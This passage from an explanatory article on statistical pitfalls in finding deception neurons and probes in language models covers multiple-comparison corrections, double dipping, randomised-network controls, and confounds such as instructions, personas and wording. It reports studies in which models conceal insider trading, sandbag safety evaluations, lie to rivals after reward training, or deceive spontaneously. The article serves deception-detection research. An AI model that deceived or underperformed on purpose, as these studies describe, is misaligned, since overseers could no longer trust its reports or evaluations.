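How good will the best one look? Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper on false positives in science, give a formula for the typical best of m results that are pure noise, measured in standard deviations:

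√(2 ln m) − (ln ln m + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln m))

For 348,160 neurons this is 5.05 − 0.50 = 4.55, so the best AUROC will be about 0.5 + 4.55 × 0.041 = 0.69. A test of this neuron that ignored the search would give a p-value of about 5 in a million. On new answers, the neuron's AUROC would be about 0.5.

With 20 answers of each kind, the best useless neuron reaches about 0.90. (The formula gives 0.92, but the normal curve it relies on overstates extreme scores in such small samples.)

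| Answers of each kind | Standard deviation of one neuron's AUROC | Best neuron in the search | Same neuron on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.90 | about 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.69 | about 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.56 | about 0.5 |

The number of neurons matters much less than the number of answers. With 100 answers of each kind, the best of 100 useless neurons would score about 0.60 and the best of a million about 0.70. Collecting more answers is therefore a better first step for reducing false positives than leaving out layers.

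### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Here the p-value threshold becomes 0.05 / 348,160, or about 1.4 in ten million. The chance that any unrelated neuron passes is then at most 5%, however the neurons are correlated. In the example with 100 answers of each kind, a neuron needs an AUROC of about 0.71 to pass.

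*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses such a test to find neurons that distinguish AI-written from human text. It scores each neuron by AUROC, applies a Bonferroni correction at a level of 0.001, and requires an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3. The AUROC cutoffs are useful with large datasets, where a neuron with an AUROC of 0.52 can pass a strict significance test even though it detects AI-written text barely better than chance.

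The Bonferroni correction would discard most neurons with a true AUROC of 0.65, since such a neuron would reach the 0.71 threshold only about one time in 20. It also doesn't remove selection bias. Any neuron that passes must have a measured score of at least 0.71, so the score is inflated whenever the neuron's true AUROC is lower than that.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The researcher sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with 0.05 × i / M. The procedure accepts the last p-value that is below its threshold, and every smaller one. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, writes the same rule as an adjusted p-value, where p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest:

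adjusted p₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × M / j, for j from i to M

With five made-up tests, the two corrections give different results:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.600 |

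Bonferroni accepts only the first result, and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first three. Benjamini–Hochberg has a weaker guarantee, which is that on average at most 5% of the accepted results are false. If a search accepts 200 neurons, about ten at most should be unrelated to deception, but there is no way to tell which ones from the test results alone. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or correlated only in certain ways. Benjamini–Hochberg is often a sensible compromise for a first list of candidates, but not for a claim about one particular neuron, because that neuron could be one of the ten.

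### Shuffling the labels

A third method measures how well luck can do in this particular dataset:

1. Score every neuron with the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the answers, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Score every neuron again and record the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a best score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

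The method depends on recording the best score across all neurons for each shuffle. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels only for the winning neuron, the comparison does not account for the search, and the best of many unrelated neurons will look highly significant. Done properly, the method limits the chance that any unrelated neuron passes to at most 5%, as Bonferroni does. It is usually less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for correlations between neurons.

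Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied this test to attention heads in Mistral 7B, though for demographics rather than deception. For each head, Robbani measured how closely the distances between the model's representations of demographic groups matched the differences in those groups' real survey answers. The six types of group included combinations of age and party, and of race and religion. Across shuffles of the groups, the 95th percentile of the best correlation among 1,024 heads was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. The best heads with the real groups reached 0.45 to 0.74 and passed the test for all six types.

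Robbani then checked for selection bias by choosing the head on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. For age and party, the best correlation fell from 0.74 to around 0.6. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, even though the original correlation had passed the shuffling test with p = 0.0155. So selection can account for a third or even half of a correlation that passes a proper correction.

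### Splitting the data

To remove selection bias, the researcher needs to score the chosen neuron on answers that weren't used to choose it. They split the answers in half before looking at any scores, then search one half and test on the other. If they test only one neuron, an ordinary 5% threshold is enough. If they test 20 finalists, they need to correct for 20 tests instead of 348,160. The second-half score is an unbiased estimate for a neuron chosen in advance, but picking the best of the 20 finalists by that score brings back a little of the bias.

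Splitting the answers in half makes the search less sensitive. With 50 answers of each kind in the first half, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to deception has a standard deviation of 0.058, and the best of many thousands of such neurons will score about 0.76 by chance. Its AUROC will then drop to about 0.5 in the second half, so the researcher will know to discard it.

Merrill and Srivastava's search for attention heads is a good model for deception research. After finding heads that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence in the card game, they froze the list and tested it on new examples of the same game. On these examples, the heads reduced the probability by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model, so at least one set that had met the 50% requirement fell slightly below it.

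Splitting fails if the researcher selects neurons using all the answers and splits only afterwards. Suppose the researcher picks the 100 of the 348,160 useless neurons with the highest AUROCs on all 200 answers. Each scores only about 0.65, but their chance correlations with the labels add up. If the neurons are independent, a detector that averages them will separate the 200 answers almost perfectly. Training a probe on 150 of the answers and testing it on the other 50 doesn't expose the problem, because those 50 were also used to pick the neurons. Using the same data for selection and testing is called double dipping. As Kamitani and Shirakawa point out, a multiple-comparisons correction can account for selecting from many results, but only independent data can fix double dipping.

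Reusing a test set can also make its results unreliable. If the neuron fails on the second half, and researchers change the token rule and try again, the second half has become part of the search. How much this matters in practice is debatable. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite researchers who built a new test set for a heavily reused benchmark. Accuracy dropped a lot, but the researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new data.

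### Similar neurons and similar answers

Neurons are often correlated with each other. Of the 22 hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues found in three searches of Gemma 3 4B, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that their probe hadn't selected. Correlation only slightly lowers the best score that a useless neuron would get by chance. If the 348,160 neurons came in groups of ten identical copies, there would be only 34,816 independent candidates, but the best useless one would still score about 0.67, compared with 0.69 if all the neurons were independent.

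The grouping has a larger effect on how to interpret a long list of neurons. The average number of false positives at the 5% level would still be 17,400, but they would come in groups of ten, so one search might find many more than another. Fifty neurons that pass together may provide only five independent pieces of evidence.

Similar answers are a worse problem. Suppose the researcher writes ten deceptive and ten honest scenarios and has a model paraphrase each one ten times. This gives 100 answers of each kind, but if a neuron reacts the same way to all paraphrases of a scenario, there are effectively only ten of each. The probability that a useless neuron activates more strongly on all ten deceptive scenarios than on any honest one, or the reverse, is 1 in 92,378. Among 348,160 useless neurons, about four will therefore separate the two groups perfectly.

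A random split won't catch neurons that match the labels only by chance. Paraphrases of each scenario end up in both halves, so a neuron that matches by chance on the first half does so again on the second. The researcher has to put all versions of a scenario in the same half. When shuffling labels, the researcher also has to shuffle them by whole scenario or, if every scenario has an honest and a deceptive answer, swap the two labels within scenarios.

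Even a modest correlation reduces the value of extra answers. Kamitani and Shirakawa give the effective number of n results with a correlation of r between them:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.1, a thousand answers are worth about ten independent ones.

Leakage between similar examples usually makes a result look better than it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in its own earlier versions, which built several training examples from each question and split them at random. Leakage can also lower the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of almost identical examples with opposite labels. A dataset of honest and deceptive answers to the same question would contain similar pairs. After a random split, many test examples had a near copy in the training data with the other label, and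 a probe at layer 8 was right only 24% of the time. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised that layer's accuracy to 56%. A researcher who compared layers using the random split could easily have picked the wrong one.

Some datasets are unaffected. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which looks for signs of errors in models' reasoning, keeping related problems together when splitting the data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. But researchers can only find this out by running both splits, and they may as well then report the result from the safer one.

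Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports a case closer to deception. Zolfaghari trained "honest" versions of five models on correct answers and "dishonest" versions on incorrect ones, then trained probes on the residual stream to distinguish them. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.9997, and keeping each question in one fold lowered it by less than 0.02. On reworded versions of the questions, it was only 0.52 to 0.59, and Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend on the questions' wording. But that doesn't easily explain why their AUROC was 0.91 to 1.00 on exam questions from a different dataset, whose wording had even less in common with the training questions. Perhaps the test with reworded questions differed in some other way too.

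The same reasoning applies to experiments that intervene on neurons. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) ran 161 experiments on groups of neurons that handle cyclic sequences such as weekdays. The experiments reused the same groups in different combinations, so the researchers averaged the results into 42 pairs of tasks before testing significance.

### More choices, more candidates

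Researchers may also try several layers, token rules, scores and thresholds, and each combination is another chance for a useless neuron to score well by luck. With five token rules and four ways of preparing the activations, the 348,160 neurons produce almost seven million scores. If these were all independent, the best score from a useless neuron would rise from 0.69 to about 0.71.

That's a small increase, because the search was already so large. The problem is much bigger when the analysis gives a yes-or-no answer. If someone runs an analysis in 14 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 51%. Readers normally see only the version that gave a positive result.

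*A Few Bad Neurons*, a study of sycophancy that uses learned features, tested combinations of layers and kept the most accurate one. For Gemma 2 2B, it ended up with nine layers, and those nine alone can be combined in 511 ways. Choosing the best layer may have little effect on measured accuracy, though. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a probe's accuracy at the best of 12 layers differed by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, from its accuracy when other data determined the layer. But searching 12 layers that share a residual stream is very different from searching hundreds of thousands of neurons, so this result is of little use for predicting how far the best neuron's score will fall.

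One way to account for all these choices is to repeat them each time the labels are shuffled. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies how models respond to conflicts between values, had only 100 examples for a probe with 8,192 inputs, so the probe could fit any labels perfectly. The researchers therefore tuned it on one part of the data, tested it on another, and repeated this procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. Testing each layer separately doesn't account for choosing the best layer, which requires running every layer on each shuffle and keeping the best result.

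### How *Truth Neurons* handles selection

*Truth Neurons* is one of the few neuron studies to identify double dipping as a risk and guard against it. It looks for neurons that help a model choose true answers. Choosing true answers is related to honesty, but none of the paper's examples is a lie. The paper also counts units in the attention blocks as neurons.

The study used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Each prompt gave a true and a false answer, labelled A and B in random order, and the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly. They used integrated gradients to measure how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the true answer, then subtracted its contribution to the probability of the false one.

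The researchers applied two filters. The first checked, for each example, whether a neuron's value reached a certain percentage of the largest value in the model for its type of layer. The second kept only neurons that did so in at least 40% of the examples. The researchers used a t-test with a Bonferroni correction to check whether a neuron favoured true answers on average. They selected neurons on one half of the data and ran the statistical tests on the other half, so that the selection would not bias the tests.

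Finally, they set the selected neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Truth neurons | No change | Random neurons off | Truth neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 |
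| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 |

Switching off 37 selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 19 percentage points, while switching off 37 random ones did not lower it. This result is hard to dismiss, but the precautions don't rule out every problem.

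The biggest gap is in how the researchers chose the percentage for the first filter. According to the appendix, they started at 20% and adjusted it by hand for each model until they saw a "noticeable performance difference" and the model could still follow instructions. The final values were between 1% and 25%. The performance difference is also the study's main result, so the researchers tuned the selection towards the outcome they wanted to test. The paper doesn't mention using separate questions for this tuning. If someone tried ten sets of unimportant neurons and kept the one that lowered accuracy most, that set would also tend to lower accuracy more than a random set chosen without tuning.

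It is also unclear how much the split protects the accuracy figures. The paper reports running the accuracy test on TruthfulQA but doesn't specify whether it used all the questions or only the second half. Either way, the test uses the same dataset that was used to select the neurons.

For the significance test, the researchers measured accuracy ten times, changing only the order of the two answers, and treated the ten measurements as independent samples. This shows that a drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but it can't show that the drop would occur with other questions, because the questions were the same every time.

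This matters a great deal for OLMo-2-7B, whose accuracy fell from 50.8% to 49.4% with 655 neurons switched off. The drop counts as statistically significant in the study, but it amounts to about 11 questions if the test used all 790. If switching off the neurons changed 100 answers at random, for better or worse, a net change of ten would be quite normal. The model was also barely better than guessing before the change, so many of the correct answers used to search for truth neurons must have been lucky guesses.

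The study also tested the neurons on two other datasets, TriviaQA and the exam questions of MMLU, which is a better safeguard against tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 7.7 points on TriviaQA and 7.4 on MMLU. In Qwen2.5-3B it hardly changed. But the study reports no comparison with random neurons on these datasets, so the drops could reflect general damage to the model. OLMo-2-7B again gives the strongest reason for doubt, because its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on TriviaQA but from 50.8% to 28.1% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Neurons that encode truthfulness are unlikely to affect the two datasets so differently, so these may have more to do with answering multiple-choice exams.

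### A network with nothing to find

Brain researchers had these problems before AI researchers did. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found apparent activity in the salmon's brain because it tested many locations without correcting for multiple comparisons. The same year, other researchers showed that double dipping, or using the same data to select brain regions and to measure their effects, had produced implausibly high correlations between brain activity and personality. They recommended splitting the data in half, as *Truth Neurons* does.

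*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment on BERT, an early language model. The researchers replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Many directions in its layers correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe could also predict this more accurately than guessing.

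A correction for chance, which the researchers deliberately left out, should remove the correlations. It would not remove the probe's success, which is real. A network with random weights still turns different words into different vectors, so its average activation depends on which words a sentence contains. The probe can make some predictions from words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" alone.

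The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on many copies with random weights, then calculating a p-value in the same way as for shuffled labels. The researchers tested BERT against 100 such copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model recognised positive reviews much better than guessing would, but none was significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the random copies.

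A deception search could use the same test. The researcher would feed the recorded prompts and replies to a randomised copy of the model, search all its neurons, and compare the best score with the real model's best score. They can't compare individual neurons, because neuron 271 in the random copy doesn't correspond to neuron 271 in the original. If the best neuron scores 0.85 in both models, differences in the texts themselves are enough to explain the result. For instance, half of the prompts might contain the word "lie".

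A control task tests the same network on a meaningless question. For example, the researcher could label each scenario by coin toss, give all its paraphrases the same label, and search for neurons that predict the labels. If a neuron still predicts them on the held-out answers, paraphrases have leaked across the split. Zolfaghari ran a similar control, training two further versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could distinguish these versions with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. Training any two versions separately apparently leaves a recognisable trace, so a near-perfect score for distinguishing "honest" from "dishonest" versions doesn't show that the probe detects honesty. However, the differences between the honest and dishonest versions mostly lay along different directions from those between the randomly trained versions, which suggests that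 this trace doesn't fully explain the score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. The first is estimation error, which covers everything that varies by chance, including uncorrected multiple comparisons. Statistical corrections and new data address it. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. If deception depends on thousands of neurons together, the best single neuron might score only 0.6 on new answers, and a better search among single neurons wouldn't help.

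The third problem is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper's example is a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and gives an output if either is active. "A does it" and "B does it" both fit, because the network works the same way with only A or only B. Since the two units are interchangeable, researchers can't choose between these explanations even by preferring the simplest one. They have to ask a different question, such as what happens if they activate A with no input. The network then gives an output, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. The paper presents this as the deepest of the four problems, and no correction or larger sample solves it.

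In the fourth, the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, such as concluding that a network computes a property because a probe can read it. Randomised networks catch many such cases, but shuffled labels don't. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), simple word counts predicted a prompt's label with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. The result clearly wasn't luck, and a neuron that only responded to those words would have passed every correction for multiple comparisons.

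## What else a candidate neuron might be tracking

Suppose a neuron has passed every test so far. The researcher picked it using half of the van dealer's replies, it reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the other half, and none of 999 shuffles of the labels produced a score that high. The result is very unlikely to be luck, but the deceptive replies differ from the honest ones in other ways too, and the neuron may track one of those differences instead of deception.

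To check, the researcher compares two groups of replies that share the suspected feature, but only one group is deceptive. A neuron that tracks only that feature will score about 0.5.

| What the neuron may track | Deceptive group | Honest group |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to lie | Obeys an order to hide the fault | Gets the same order but admits the fault |
| The falsity of the sentence | Says "The gearbox is fine" to fool the buyer | Says the same in a game of opposites that the buyer proposed |
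| Negation | Says "No, there's no fault" about a faulty van | Says the same about a sound van |
| A persona | Lies as a pushy salesman | Tells the truth as the same pushy salesman |
| Format or length | Lies in one short sentence | Answers honestly in one short sentence |
| The topic of deception | Plans a lie and tells it | Explains truthfully how dealers hide faults |
| Effort or conflict | Lies to make the sale | Admits the fault although it loses the sale |

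Each comparison rules out only one explanation. A neuron that responds to talk of deception could pass the test for negation easily.

### Crossing deception with falsity

In most datasets, the honest answers are true and the deceptive ones are false. A crossed design adds the two missing combinations:

- *Honest and true.* "It slips when it's hot."
- *Honest and false.* "The gearbox is fine", in the game of opposites.
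- *Deceptive and true.* The half-truth about the oil change and the morning's drive.
- *Deceptive and false.* "The gearbox is fine", to fool the buyer.

Ordinary mistakes are unsuitable examples for the honest and false group. If the inspection report wrongly passes the gearbox, the model has no information that "The gearbox is fine" is false, so no neuron can respond to the statement being false.

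Here are four made-up neurons, with their average activation in each group:

| Neuron | Honest, true | Honest, false | Deceptive, true | Deceptive, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| V | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| W | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| X | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Neuron U activates when a reply is false, and V activates when it is deceptive. W activates only when a reply is both, and X responds partly to each property. The usual two-condition design compares only honest, true replies with deceptive, false ones. All four neurons have the same values in those conditions, so no score, correction or larger sample can distinguish them using that data.

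The arithmetic shows why. Write HT, HF, DT and DF for the four averages, in the order of the columns. Then

deception effect = ½ × [(DT − HT) + (DF − HF)]

falsity effect = ½ × [(HF − HT) + (DF − DT)]

The two effects add up to DF − HT, the only difference the two-condition design measures. This sum is 2.0 for every neuron in the table, but it comes entirely from falsity for U, entirely from deception for V, and equally from both for W and X.

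With equal numbers of replies in all four groups, and no variation within a group, the AUROC for deception is 0.5 for U, 1.0 for V, 0.75 for W and 0.875 for X. W detects lies perfectly but misses half-truths, so whether it counts as a failure depends on whether the definition of deception includes half-truths.

The group of deceptive but true responses is the hardest to fill. Luikham (2026) planned to include misleading truths in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, a study of Llama 3.1 70B, but had difficulty getting the model to produce them without an instruction. Omissions were much easier to get, and they can fill this group as long as everything the model does say is true.

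### Why held-out data can't reveal the problem

A neuron like U also passes a test on held-out replies from the same two conditions, because those replies mix up the same two properties. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with probes for truth, in a game where the prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1) and the speaker claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the bit and rivals its opposite.

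Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then trained a probe on the ally trials to read the true bit from the residual stream. With allies, the true bit is also the expected answer, so the probe could have learned either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the expected answer.

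At the final layer, the probe's AUROC for the true bit on rival trials was 0.006. A researcher might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. (That probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may simply read a copy of it.)

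In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes for the true bit were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. On rival trials, one was 8.0% accurate and the other was 98.6% accurate.

### The instruction to lie

Much of the work on deception probes builds on a design that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested in 2025. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describes the design. The researcher inserts the same factual sentence as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a deceptive one. A probe learns to predict from the residual stream which instruction the model was given. It doesn't see the last five tokens, so it can't react to whether "The blue whale is the..." ends in a true or a false claim.

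Falsity and wording can't explain the probe's success in training, because both groups contain the same sentence. But the instruction predicts the label perfectly, so the probe could be tracking the instruction instead of deception. The model also never decides to deceive anybody.

On Llama 3.3 70B, Apollo's probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The insider-trading scenario gives the model a motive to deceive but doesn't tell it to, so the probes must track more than the wording of an instruction. However, GPT-4o did about as well just by reading the transcripts, and the probes sometimes flagged responses that were plainly honest.

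Later tests were less favourable. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, the average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. Scores on individual datasets ranged from 0.984, where the model tried to convince a user of a false claim, to 0.374, where it was pressured to lie about facts it knew.

The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance among Natarajan and colleagues' probes, while the choice of factual sentences explained only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture the intent to deceive and not the content of the statement. But the same figures would result if each probe mainly learned to recognise the situation that its own instructions described. The standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. In a scenario about Boeing that set loyalty against truthfulness, it flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because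 the role called for a lie.

Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and report that the best raised the average AUROC to 0.797. This figure is subject to selection bias because they ran all the probes on each dataset and reported the highest score. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, is probably too big for selection bias to explain, but some of the small gains may not be real.

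The best check on the instruction is to keep it fixed and compare the replies that obey it with those that don't. If half of the prompts contain the order to lie, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree at a rate of

½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to lie]

With lying rates of 5% and 80%, the labels agree on 87.5% of the replies. Researchers need the other 12.5% to distinguish an instruction neuron from a deception neuron, but filtering out disobedient replies removes them.

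Jayabahu tried this comparison on instruction probes in the secret-bit game. Only two of the five test sets had enough replies of both kinds, and the AUROC for actual lying was 0.607 in one and 0.080 in the other. In another test, probes still distinguished the instructions when the inserted replies were not about the bit and so contained no lies.

### Deception with and without an order

In spontaneous deception, the model deceives without being told to. Luikham compared this with instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B, using probes and directions in the residual stream. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and the user asked about the fact. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous set, it only gave the model an incentive, and another model labelled the responses.

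Luikham computed a deception direction for each set by subtracting the average activation on honest responses from the average on deceptive ones. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. At layer 35 of 80, over the response tokens, the cosine was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 for random directions. The directions therefore partly overlap. The squared cosine, which is the share of one direction that lies along the other, is about 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008.

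The probes transferred better one way than the other:

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |

The gap may look smaller than it is because the instructed probe's 0.893 is the best result from several token combinations. When classifying the type of deception, probes trained on instructed responses correctly identified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous responses correctly identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

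One likely reason is that a probe trained on instructed deception can succeed by detecting the instruction. The spontaneous set has no such instruction, so a probe trained on it can't rely on one. Luikham similarly suggests that the spontaneous set's noisier labels made its probes rely less on features of the setting. This is a reason to select neurons using spontaneous deception and test them on instructed deception.

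The spontaneous responses came from different scenarios, so the probe might have detected which scenarios were most likely to elicit deception. Luikham's data make this unlikely, because a probe trained on the spontaneous set had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530 at the last prompt token, where the model has already processed the scenario. The design doesn't rule out that the probe tracks falsity, though, because a fabrication is both deceptive and false.

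Luikham also added the directions to the residual stream and had a model score the new responses for deception from 0 to 100:

| Prompts | Type | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| With an incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| With an order to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
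| With an order to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Luikham reports that instructed directions generally steer better than spontaneous ones, but this is clear in these figures only for fabrication. The model rarely fabricated anything in the spontaneous set, so the spontaneous fabrication direction was estimated from few examples and may just be less accurate.

### Personas and compliance

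A prompt that makes a model play a flat-earther makes it say false things, so a neuron could separate false statements from true ones by tracking the persona. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered questions correctly as an ordinary assistant and wrongly as one of 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist.

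The researchers tested probes from earlier work on these answers in two ways. They first placed each answer after the prompt that had produced it. They then placed both answers after the persona prompt, so that the persona no longer predicted the label.

Researchers have built tests in which the truth conflicts with another property. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model assigns a higher probability to another wrong answer than to the right one.

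The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Scores below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rate the false answer as more honest.

| Probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 | 0.399 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.720 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 | 1.000 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 | 0.639 |
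| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two columns show how much a probe's score can depend on the prompt. Apollo's instruction-pair probe scores reasonably well when the prompts differ, but falls below chance when both answers follow the same persona prompt. The DolusChat probe's score hardly changes, probably because its training data paired a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt. But it fails the compliance test almost completely. The truthful replies in its training data repeat what the system prompt says, so the probe may have learned to detect agreement with the prompt.

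Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts and added prompts that order the model to answer wrongly, so that neither obedience nor likelihood could serve as a proxy for truth. However, they count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, even when the model is playing a character and may not be deceiving anybody. By the standard of the crossed design, their probe detects falsity very well and would probably behave like neuron U.

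A probe that passes several such tests may still fail one that wasn't included. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on the compliance and likelihood tests and on a third test involving a character's private beliefs, but it scored 0.171 when both answers had the same persona prompt.

A persona can also shift what a model appears to represent as true. In Ghosh's experiment with the persona of a scholar from 1500, truth probes followed the persona, yet removing the truth directions barely changed the answers. A neuron could also track the persona's beliefs while other parts of the model produce the answer. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared truth probes under liberal and conservative personas in eight models. The significant differences in how the probes rated controversial statements were all in the expected direction, except for one in Gemma 3 4B.

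*When role playing do models believe what they say* separates a persona's beliefs from the truth by comparing two sets of claims that are all false today. For a character such as Darwin, one set contains claims that people of his time believed, and the other contains claims on the same topic that they didn't. A neuron that tracks falsity should respond equally to both sets, while a neuron that tracks the character's beliefs should respond differently to them.

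A researcher could also wrongly discard a real deception neuron by testing it only on role-play. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which persona the model has adopted. A neuron that tracks deception in the ordinary assistant might therefore not activate when the model plays somebody else.

### Wording, length and averaging

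Deceptive and honest responses often differ in form, and how much this matters depends on how tokens are combined. An experiment on Llama 3.2 3B measured this effect using Apollo's data. The researcher trained two probes on role-playing dialogues, one averaging over the whole response and the other using only the last four tokens, then tested how well each identified deliberately wrong answers among 912 multiple-choice responses. A second run replaced the text around each chosen answer with a fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is..."

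| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same change in wording raised one score by 0.207 and lowered the other by 0.192. All four scores are poor, but someone who tried only one averaging rule could have concluded that the original wording hid the signal or that it provided the signal, depending on which rule they chose. The fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which feature of the text the probes used.

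A question's subject also predicted its label. The questions came from two sets, one of general exam questions and one about hazardous knowledge, and the set alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. A neuron that responded to hazardous subjects would have looked like an excellent deception neuron on this data.

Results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a search may even favour such features. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing responses. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm its account of insider trading, 0.706 on the model's initial report and 0.606 on deliberately poor test answers. They then broke the training activations down into their 100 main directions of variation and used labelled examples from the new datasets to look for a small subset that transferred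 better.

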